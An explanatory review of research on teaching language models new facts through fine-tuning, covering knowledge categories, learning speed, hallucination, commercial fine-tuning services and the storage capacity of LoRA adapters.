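# Limits of teaching language models new factual knowledge through fine-tuning

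## What does it mean for a language model to know a fact, and how can one be added?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction, and stores a great deal of information about the world in them. This is why a model can name the capital of France without an internet connection. Most of this information comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage, which uses a vast collection of web pages, books and code. Developers then usually fine-tune the resulting base model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions or suits a particular job.

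Fine-tuning can in principle also teach new facts, which would be useful because the world changes after pretraining ends and companies hold documents that no model has been trained on. It could also be misused. A developer may leave dangerous subject matter out of the pretraining text and then publish the weights, in which case safety depends partly on how hard it is to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Research from the past few years has found fine-tuning to be a slow and error-prone way to add facts, but how much we can conclude from that finding depends on what we mean by a model knowing something.

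### How pretraining leaves facts in the weights

Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next. An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as a fact. If the statement that Paris is the capital of France appears in many places in the corpus, raising the probability of "France" after "Paris is the capital of" lowers the loss.

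In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo, an openly documented model, inserted passages about invented entities into the ordinary pretraining text, and tracked the probability of key phrases from those passages. Each encounter raised the probability at once, but the gain faded as the model trained on other text. Repeated encounters added up. From the rate of fading, the team inferred a threshold spacing between mentions of a fact, beyond which each gain disappears before the next mention and the model never learns to produce the fact, however long pretraining lasts. That would explain why models do badly on obscure subjects. But *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing knowledge back to pretraining data, shows models both learning and forgetting facts as pretraining goes on, in a pattern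 that frequency alone does not explain.

Chang and colleagues also tested each invented passage at three depths: the exact sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a statement that combines several sentences. The immediate gain was largest for the exact sentence and smallest for the combination. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) describe this difference in *How do language models learn facts?* as one between memorising and knowing. A model that can only complete one particular string about Paris has memorised it, whereas a model that knows the fact can use it whatever the wording.

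Zucchet and colleagues summarise earlier work on how the transformer, the standard language model architecture, recalls facts. In this rough account, early attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, combine the parts of a name into one representation. Feed-forward layers use this representation as a key to retrieve information stored in their weights. A late attention layer then selects the attribute the sentence calls for, such as a birthplace. In their own experiments, with a small model and made-up biographies, the attention circuits formed first, while accuracy plateaued, and the model learned facts about individuals only afterwards. A correct answer therefore requires the model both to store the fact in its weights and to be able to retrieve it when given the question.

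### Four ways to add a fact

A fact is new to a model if the model cannot produce it before the training in question, except by a lucky guess. For example, the invented fact that the cellist Oriel Tamsgard was born in Aarhus is new to every model because none has been trained on it.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with desired answers, such as "Where was Oriel Tamsgard born?" with "Aarhus". Developers usually compute the loss on the answer alone, so the training signal about Tamsgard comes from only a token or two. The example also uses a single phrasing and trains the model only to name the town when given the person.

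Continued pretraining trains the model on ordinary text with the original pretraining objective. The text might include a concert programme that reads "Tamsgard, who was born in Aarhus and took up the cello at nine, returns to the hall this spring", and the model is trained to predict every token. Such training usually uses millions or billions of tokens from one domain, so Tamsgard's birthplace may appear in several documents, worded differently. If there are too few real documents, developers can use another language model to write variations on them, called synthetic data.

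A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter changes which numbers are adjusted during training and can be used with any training text, such as the question about Tamsgard or the concert programme. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

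Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search system finds the concert programme and places it in the prompt before the question, so the model only has to read "Aarhus" from the text. Without the programme in the prompt, the model no longer has the fact. Researchers call it an open-book question when the prompt includes the source text. The other methods should be tested with closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its weights.

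### Measuring what a model knows

A single closed-book answer is poor evidence of whether a model knows a fact, because the answer can change with the examples in the prompt and most systems choose tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

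Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, allow for this by measuring P_correct(q, a; M, T), the probability that model M gives the correct answer a to question q at temperature T. For each type of question, they wrote ten four-shot prompts, which show four solved questions of that type before the one to be answered so that a base model replies in the right format. They took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5 from each prompt, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. They then estimated P_correct as the share of correct answers, separately for the greedy and sampled groups.

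They applied the procedure to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and to EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from the Wikidata database. Each question falls into one of four categories, the first three of which count as Known.

| Category | Condition | Training questions | Example, with correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_correct = 1 at T = 0 | 19,528 (24%) | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
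| MaybeKnown | P_correct between 0 and 1 at T = 0 | 20,674 (25%) | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | P_correct = 0 at T = 0, but above 0 at T > 0 | 13,825 (17%) | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | P_correct = 0 at both | 27,673 (34%) | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Scott McGrew question shows how questions are sorted. The greedy answers, which included "film director" and "actor", were all wrong. The sampled answers included "musician" and, at least once, the correct answer, "journalist". Suppose that 3 of the 160 samples were right. Then P_correct is 0/10 = 0 at temperature zero and 3/160, or about 0.02, above it, so the question is WeaklyKnown. It would have been MaybeKnown if one greedy answer had been right, and Unknown if no answer of either kind had been.

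Later studies adapt the scheme and slightly change what the labels mean. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) discards the two middle categories, so "Known" there means only HighlyKnown. It also keeps some HighlyKnown facts out of the training data to test what a model still knows after fine-tuning.

The labels are estimates and can be wrong in either direction. A fact may be labelled Known because the model guessed correctly. For PaLM 2-S, only 5% of questions asking which country a place is in were Unknown, against 53% of questions about birthplaces, and part of that difference must come from there being so few countries to choose from. Strict marking can make a fact look Unknown when the model knows it. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and of 100 failed answers they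 inspected, 10 were paraphrases or differed only in how specific they were. The Benedict question looks vulnerable to this error, as several American states have a place of that name. Sampling can also miss a correct answer by chance. If the answer has a 1% probability on each draw, 160 independent draws will miss it about one time in five.

The evidence offered for the Unknown label is that, after fine-tuning on other questions, the model still answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. This is good evidence that few of these facts were easy to retrieve. It is weaker evidence that they were absent from the weights, because the model would also get a question wrong if the fact were stored but hard to retrieve.

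### Storage and recall

Three newer studies suggest that such facts are common. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. The score can be external, based on the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, or internal, based on its hidden states, the intermediate values inside the network. For the internal score, the team trained a simple linear classifier on the hidden states from other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

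One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, giving eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them ordered three pairs correctly, with "BMW" far ahead, while ranking by the internal score ordered all eight correctly. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. Across three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the model never generated the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, but the internal score ranked it first once the researchers added it to the list by hand. P_correct would classify most of those questions as Unknown. However, recognizing a supplied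 answer does not show that an ordinary prompt could elicit it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, draw the same distinction from behaviour alone, so they could include models whose weights are private. They call a fact encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They call it known only if the model also answers four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but fail the reversed question, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Of 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98%, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four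 out of four. The definitions cannot explain all of it, because reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to generate the answer but, in nearly all models, no harder when it could choose from a list. This suggests a problem with recall.

Models can recall more facts when they reason, writing out intermediate text before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that in models built for reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of those not encoded. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, counting how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. Reasoning raised that figure for every model, in some cases nearly doubling it. Some of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. Replacing the reasoning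 with "Let me think." over and over raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on EntityQuestions from 46% to 55%. Most of the remaining benefit comes from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model was wrong without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It was also right with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the list with the answer removed, but not when they replaced the list with meaningless filler.

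No weights changed in any of these comparisons, so the extra correct answers cannot come from new knowledge. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) shows that training can also make a model better at retrieving knowledge already in its weights, in this case through reinforcement learning. A model that scores higher on a subject after fine-tuning may therefore have learned the subject or become better at retrieving what it learned in pretraining, and the score alone does not show which.

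Invented facts avoid the ambiguity, because the model cannot already know anything about a fictional person such as Oriel Tamsgard. Gekhman and colleagues decided against them in 2024 because a wholly fictional person is untypical. In most real cases of new knowledge, the model already has some information about the subject and lacks only one detail. Attaching a false detail to a real person is no better, because it may overwrite a fact the model had.

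### Two meanings of hallucination

Researchers call a false factual answer a hallucination, but those who study fine-tuning use the word for two different events. Kaplan and colleagues use it for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. For example, a model that places Milan in Italy before fine-tuning and in Greece afterwards has lost a fact, at least judging by its answers. Detecting this requires comparing the model before and after fine-tuning.

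"Hallucination" can also mean a guess at something the model never knew. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They trace such guesses first to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of them wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training stages fail to remove the habit because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" in this second sense, for overconfident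 predictions about people who were not in the training data, although Kaplan and colleagues cite them for the first.

A report that fine-tuning "increases hallucination" can mean that the model has lost facts or that it guesses more readily, and these problems need different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain reduces guessing but does not restore lost facts. Some facts that seem lost may still be in the weights, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors they count may reflect damaged recall.

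## How quickly does supervised fine-tuning absorb new facts?

A model fine-tuned on a mixture of Known and Unknown questions learns to answer the Known ones within a few passes through the data but needs many more passes to learn the Unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues measured this in 2024 and wrote that language models "struggle" to acquire new knowledge through fine-tuning. Later experiments confirm the difference in speed but give less support to the word "struggle", because models learn nearly all the new facts if training repeats them often enough.

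### The experiment on PaLM 2-S

EntityQuestions covers 24 types of fact, called relations, such as a person's birthplace or a musician's record label. Gekhman and colleagues chose 12 of them at random and built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of Unknown questions from set to set. Within each set, every relation had the same percentage of Unknown questions. Otherwise, the Unknown questions would have included many about birthplaces and the Known questions many about capital cities, and any difference in learning speed might have come from the kind of question.

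The team trained the model for 50 epochs, meaning 50 passes through the training set. After each epoch, they measured accuracy on the training questions and on a development set of questions not used for training.

Development accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then, with every mixture, PaLM 2-S answered most of the Known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. By epoch 50 it answered every training question correctly, but its development accuracy had fallen because learning new facts made it wrong about some old ones. Many developers stop training at the development peak (early stopping), which here would have produced a model that had learned few of the new facts in its training data.

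Learning one set of Unknown facts also gave models almost no help in answering questions about other Unknown facts. The team trained each model on questions from a single category, again using 6,142, and tested it on new questions from all the categories. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Training questions | MaybeKnown test questions, at development peak | Unknown test questions, at development peak | Unknown test questions, after 50 epochs |
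|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 60.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 69.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 59.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Unknown | 52.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

A model trained on MaybeKnown questions scored about ten points higher on other MaybeKnown questions than a model trained on HighlyKnown ones. The model already partly knew those answers, and training made it better at producing them. Training on Unknown questions brought no comparable improvement on other Unknown questions. After 50 epochs, the model could give all 6,142 answers it had trained on but still failed nearly all the Unknown test questions. This is expected, because knowing one person's birthplace does not help a model work out another's.

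Training a model on facts it half knows seems to improve its recall of other facts a little. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two open-weight models on MaybeKnown questions alone, then sorted all their questions into categories again. About 3% of the Unknown questions for Qwen2-7B, and 8% for Llama 3 8B, had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although neither model had trained on them. The figures for WeaklyKnown questions were 31% and 43%. Li and colleagues propose that the models inferred new facts from the ones they had learned. Easier recall of facts already in the weights would produce the same pattern, and would also explain why the WeaklyKnown questions moved most. Some of the movement is noise, because sorting the same model twice gives slightly different categories.

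### Why known answers take fewer repetitions

Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Ernest Holmes" when asked who founded Science of Mind, and 0.0001 to "Hubbard County" when asked where Benedict is. The training losses (the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities) are then about 0.7 and 9.2. "Ernest Holmes" is already the most likely answer, and the model mostly has to learn to reply with just a name. Every training example teaches this format, so thousands of examples push the weights in the same direction in each epoch. For the second question, the model has to learn to rank "Hubbard County" above Louisiana, New Mexico and many other places, but only one example links the county to Benedict, and it appears once per epoch.

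PaLM 2-S may have learned unknown facts slowly for some reason other than their being new to it. Such facts tend to concern obscure people and places, which might be harder to learn about because of their unusual names, for example. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing everyone in their data. They taught the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of these people through continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about both those people and others who were new to it. After three epochs, the model correctly answered over 95% of the training questions about known facts and about 50% of those about new ones. After 20 epochs, it also answered over 95% of the questions about new facts correctly. Prior knowledge therefore speeds up learning even when the people in the data don't differ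 in fame.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) found that a model learned facts faster the more often it could already produce them before training. The study taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 800 codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for signs and symptoms of disease in which ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. Before training, the model was sampled 50 times for each term. Codes that appeared in at least 10% of the samples took an average of 1.0 epoch to learn, as tested with greedy decoding. Codes that appeared at least once but in fewer than 10% took 3.4 epochs, and codes that never appeared took 11.4. By epoch 20, the model had learned 98% of the codes that had appeared at least once and 70% of the others.

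Each epoch contained five differently worded prompts for every code, so 11.4 epochs amount to 57 exposures. That is probably an underestimate, because the model had still not learned some codes by epoch 20, and it is unknown how long those would have taken. The study also counts a code as learned the first time the model gets it right, even if the model gets it wrong in a later epoch. Codes are a hard case, though, because the digits can't be inferred from the word "ataxia".

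Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 codes from a second vocabulary, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on codes outside the training set. Its answers for 22 of 379 codes (5.8%) changed from wrong to right at some point in the 20 epochs. Nearly all the improvement was among codes that the model had occasionally produced before training. This agrees with the results for PaLM 2-S that fine-tuning on some facts can help a model recall others it partly knows, but does not add facts it lacks.

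Models also absorb some new facts faster than others. In *Autolearn* (2026), three epochs of question-and-answer training raised a model's success rate on a question about graphene from near zero to 54%, while a question about banana-shaped galaxies reached only 6%. Questions the model could sometimes answer beforehand gained most, and two of them rose to 80% and 86%.

### Exposures in pretraining and in fine-tuning

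Dang and colleagues describe one, three and five epochs as typical of fine-tuning in practice. If a fact appears in a single training example, the model trains on it one to five times, always in the same words. During pretraining, a well-known fact appears throughout the run, in many documents and wordings. Rare facts lack this repetition and variety, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikhil Kandpal and others as evidence that models learn them poorly.

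In one of their pretraining experiments, Chang and colleagues showed OLMo an invented passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each step processed a batch of 2,048 text sequences, so the model saw about 200,000 other sequences between showings. The showings raised the probability the model assigned to the passage's facts. After the last one, each doubling of the number of steps erased roughly the same share of the original gain. Ten identical copies raised the probability more than ten paraphrases did, but the gain from the copies faded faster, and the two were about level by the end of the run.

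Fine-tuning on a small dataset brings repetitions of a fact much closer together. In the PaLM 2-S experiment, only about 6,000 short questions separated them. But this close spacing may be necessary, because fine-tuning also tends to use small batches. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, OLMo gained more from each exposure but forgot faster, and the amount of other text it could train on before losing a new fact shrank by a factor of dozens.

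Chang and colleagues found no sign that a model becomes less able to take in facts as its training goes on. OLMo gained about as much per exposure after 170 billion tokens of training as after 500 billion or 1.5 trillion, and the 7-billion-parameter version gained more than the 1-billion-parameter one. All their tests used the pretraining procedure, so they do not measure fine-tuning directly. But they suggest that pretraining teaches more facts than fine-tuning because it repeats them more often and in more forms, and that how long the model has already trained matters little.

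The number of repetitions needed also depends on what counts as learning. *FictionalQA* (2025) introduces a dataset of invented documents and questions about them. In one test, models train repeatedly on the documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and then have to reproduce the last 50 tokens of each document. The models quickly memorised the text word for word. The paper attributes this to the style of the documents, which resembles text the models have seen before and so is easier to learn than random strings. However, completing a document from its opening is easier than answering a question about it, so the number of epochs needed for one is a poor guide to the number needed for the other.

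### Speed and cost

Gekhman and colleagues explain in a footnote that when they say models "struggle" to learn new facts, they mean slow convergence. Their model had learned every new fact in its training set by epoch 50. Kaplan and colleagues have since trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recall about 95% of 8,000 Unknown facts, and all of the invented facts in sets of up to a million. Gekhman's 2024 result is therefore about how fast a model learns, and it sets no upper limit on how much fine-tuning can teach.

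Although fine-tuning absorbs new facts slowly, teaching a model a few thousand of them takes trivial computation compared with pretraining. Fifty epochs of 6,142 questions come to about 307,000 short examples. OLMo's pretraining covers that many sequences, most of them much longer, in 150 steps.

Learning one Unknown fact does not help a model learn the next, so each needs its own example and repetitions, and the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of facts. Teaching a whole subject this way requires breaking it into questions and answers first. Because facts need repetition, a developer who fine-tunes for three epochs to change a model's style will teach it only some of the new facts in the data, while one who sets out to teach a fixed list of answers can expect to succeed. Longer training also does more damage to what the model knew before.

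These learning curves come mostly from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they do not show how many repetitions the much larger models of 2026 need. Larger models may need fewer, because OLMo gained more per exposure at 7 billion parameters than at the smaller size, but two sizes are too few to show how far this trend continues.

### Commercial fine-tuning services in 2024

The early results in *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) do look like outright failure. *FineTuneBench* tested the OpenAI and Google services that let customers fine-tune models without access to the weights. Five models, all since superseded, were trained for up to 30 epochs. Some of the questions came from news articles published in September 2024, after the models' training data ended. Another 150 were about 25 fictional people, covering details such as weight, occupation and favourite colour. The table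 shows the best accuracy at any epoch on the training questions and on reworded versions of them.

| Model | News, as trained | News, reworded | People, as trained | People, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 99% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 91% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 5% | 1% |

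The OpenAI models memorised most of the answers within 10 to 20 epochs, similar to the open-weight results. Their accuracy on reworded questions kept rising with further repetitions, even after they could answer the original questions. For the news questions, the reworded test also changed the prompt's instructions and layout, which may explain some of the gap in accuracy between the original and reworded questions.

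The models often could not use the facts they had memorised to answer different questions correctly. One learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, and gave the same answer when the researchers changed the year to 2030. Fine-tuning did not help any model compare two of the fictional people, such as by identifying which was heavier. On yes-or-no questions about a single person, such as whether someone weighs over 150 pounds, the largest improvement was from 38% to 45%.

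Wu and colleagues also tried to replace facts that the models already had. They renamed functions in the programming library scikit-learn and taught the models recent changes to medical guidelines. The OpenAI models averaged 10% on writing code with the new names and 40% on short clinical cases. They conclude that updating a fact is harder than adding one. That may be right, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the old fact, because writing code or working through a patient's case is also harder than answering a reworded question.

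The Gemini models probably failed more because of Google's fine-tuning service than because of a limited capacity to learn. After fine-tuning, they mostly answered questions about the fictional people by saying that no such person was known. Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's fine-tuning method was too weak to overcome earlier training to refuse such questions. Neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed much about its method, and the researchers left nearly all the settings at their defaults. GPT-4o mini's lead over the larger GPT-4o is poor evidence for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that small models learn facts more easily, because OpenAI may have fine-tuned the two models differently.

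## Is there enough room in the weights, or in a small adapter?

Based on measurements of storage, a lack of space is unlikely to explain why models are slow to learn a few thousand new facts, and it probably doesn't explain it for several hundred thousand either. Space could still be limited, because pretraining may already have filled the weights, and a typical LoRA adapter has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the model it modifies. It becomes a plausible limit when an adapter has to absorb billions of tokens of text.

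### Counting memorised information in bits

Some facts contain more information than others, so researchers measure storage in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and 11 bits settle a choice among 2,048 (2¹¹). Software can also use a language model to compress text. If the model assigns a text probability p, the compressed text takes up about −log₂ p bits. The better the model has memorised the text, the higher p is and the fewer bits the text needs.

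A model may compress an ordinary sentence well because it memorised the sentence or because it has learned English. To separate the two, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Learning one sequence doesn't help a model predict another, so a model that has memorised nothing needs an average of at least 64 × 11 = 704 bits per sequence. Any saving below 704 must come from memorising that particular sequence. If a trained model gave every token in a sequence a probability of one half, the sequence would take 64 bits, and the model would have memorised the other 640.

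As the team trained models on larger sets of sequences, the total bits memorised rose and then levelled off. They took the highest total as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

### How much a whole model can hold

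In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the storage of facts instead of random tokens. They trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people and counted only the information in the people's names and attributes, such as birth date and employer. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, whatever their depth or width, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

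These figures vary with the model family and the training data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to another family of small models and reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures than without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, models of the same size stored only 1.3 times less.

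At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate, that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different collections, but they show how uncertain it is to extrapolate from invented biographies to real knowledge.

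All these models were trained from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that already knows a lot. If pretraining filled the weights, a model should learn less from seeing a fact late in pretraining than early on, but Chang and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that full fine-tuning of a small model pretrained on Wikipedia text could store 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as training from scratch. However, fine-tuning may have made room by overwriting what the model knew. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so anything it stores is an addition to them.

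### How much an adapter can hold

Tan and colleagues used the same random sequences to measure the capacity of adapters. Their main experiments used a model with 2.2 million parameters, small enough to train for 256,000 steps. The table gives the average number of bits stored per trainable parameter at the end of training.

| Training method | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
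|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2,215,000 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Adapters therefore store less per parameter than full fine-tuning, and those that have rank 1 or cover only the attention layers store the least. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) also proposes a law relating an adapter's size to how much text it can reproduce exactly.

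At equal size, an adapter on the feed-forward (MLP) layers stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers. In the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stored more than four times as much, though the attention adapter's result depended heavily on the training settings. This fits the view that feed-forward layers store most facts. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without feed-forward layers still reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, and fell well behind ordinary models only when exposures were reduced to 100. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, but they seem to need more repetition.

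Measuring capacity requires long training. After 16,000 steps, the readings on the small model were still 14 to 34% below their final values. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reached 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the readings were still rising when training stopped. Pretrained models also start at a disadvantage because they were trained on language, while this test uses random sequences. The small model initially needed 1,165 bits for a random sequence, and the adapter had to reduce that to 704 before any storage counted.

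A rank-16 adapter on all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. Tan and colleagues calculate that it can hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, at 2 bits per parameter. They did not test a model of that size, so the figure assumes that larger models behave like the ones they tested.

### From bits to facts

The number of facts that fit in 80 million bits depends on the size of each fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, choosing a birthplace from 200 cities takes 7.6 bits, and choosing a birth date takes 16. A person's six attributes total 47.6 bits, or about 8 bits each. At 8 bits per fact, the adapter has room for about 10 million simple facts.

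This assumes that the model already stores the possible answers, that the question names the person, and that the adapter stores facts as efficiently as it stores random tokens. Real facts may need more space, for instance to distinguish people with similar names. Even at a cautious 100 bits each, the adapter would have room for 800,000 facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks implies less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, or under 70,000 bits for a 100,000-word textbook. At that rate, the adapter could hold the knowledge in over 1,000 such books, or over 100 if the estimate is ten times too low. Storing the books word for word would take far more space.

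### Experiments with facts

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 3,000 facts it did not know, from the database DBpedia. Their rank-1 adapter, applied only to the feed-forward layers, has about 1.9 million parameters, based on the sizes listed for the same model in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). After ten passes through the data, the model answered 98% of the 3,000 questions correctly. At 2 bits per parameter, the 3,000 facts would have used less than a tenth of the adapter's capacity, even at 100 bits each.

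However, the training damaged other abilities. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| New facts in training | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 100 | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 64.9% | 29.0% |
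| 3,000 | 57.9% | 29.4% |

Training an adapter can harm the model even when the adapter has plenty of free space. Ten facts cannot have filled the adapter, yet training on them lowered MMLU accuracy more than training on 500 did. The model trained on ten facts gave the answer "Alençon" 9,393 times across the test questions. The original model declined to answer 15% of questions, but nearly all the trained models stopped declining and guessed at facts they had never known. Adding ten paraphrases of each of the 3,000 questions raised recall to 99% but lowered MMLU accuracy to 44.1%.

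Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, seem at first to have found a much lower capacity. They taught two 8-billion-parameter models invented phone numbers and false versions of well-known facts, using adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 and between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of data. At each rank, accuracy fell once the data passed a certain size, which was smaller for lower ranks. They conclude that an adapter's capacity is finite and depends on its rank.

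But 20,000 tokens is only about 800 phone entries, if each takes about 25 tokens. A random ten-digit number contains 33 bits, so the entries total about 27,000 bits, well under 1% of what a rank-2 adapter should hold at 2 bits per parameter. The training budget may explain the shortfall. Each run had 1,500 steps of eight examples, or 12,000 examples, so the model would see each entry about 300 times if there were 40 entries, but only 15 times if there were 800. Back and colleagues may therefore have measured how much an adapter can learn in a fixed amount of training, with larger adapters learning faster.

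The same reasoning may explain why Back and colleagues found that adapters of about rank 4 store the most per parameter, while Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rises with rank. A large adapter looks inefficient if there isn't enough data in the experiment to fill it. Back and colleagues also found that eight small adapters, each holding an eighth of a larger phone book, beat one large adapter with the same total number of parameters, if the system always picked the right one. But if each small adapter was trained for its own 1,500 steps, as the listed settings suggest, training also repeated each entry eight times as often as it did for the large adapter.

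### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Tan and colleagues also tested what an adapter stores when it is trained on an ordinary task. They gave a small Qwen model an adapter with 2.2 million parameters and trained it to read details from staff records supplied in the prompt. They planted secrets, such as a user's code, among the examples. These secrets appeared only in the training answers, so the model could give one afterwards only if the adapter had stored it.

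With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones. An eight-digit secret contains 26.4 bits. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a secret that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. All 36 eight-digit secrets together contain about 950 bits, and an adapter of this size should hold over 4 million, so the shortfall must have come from too few repetitions rather than too little space.

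Reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets. In this method, the model generates several answers to each question, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model never generated a correct eight-digit secret, so there was nothing to reward. For each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times, it generated 1,536 answers, and at most ten were right.

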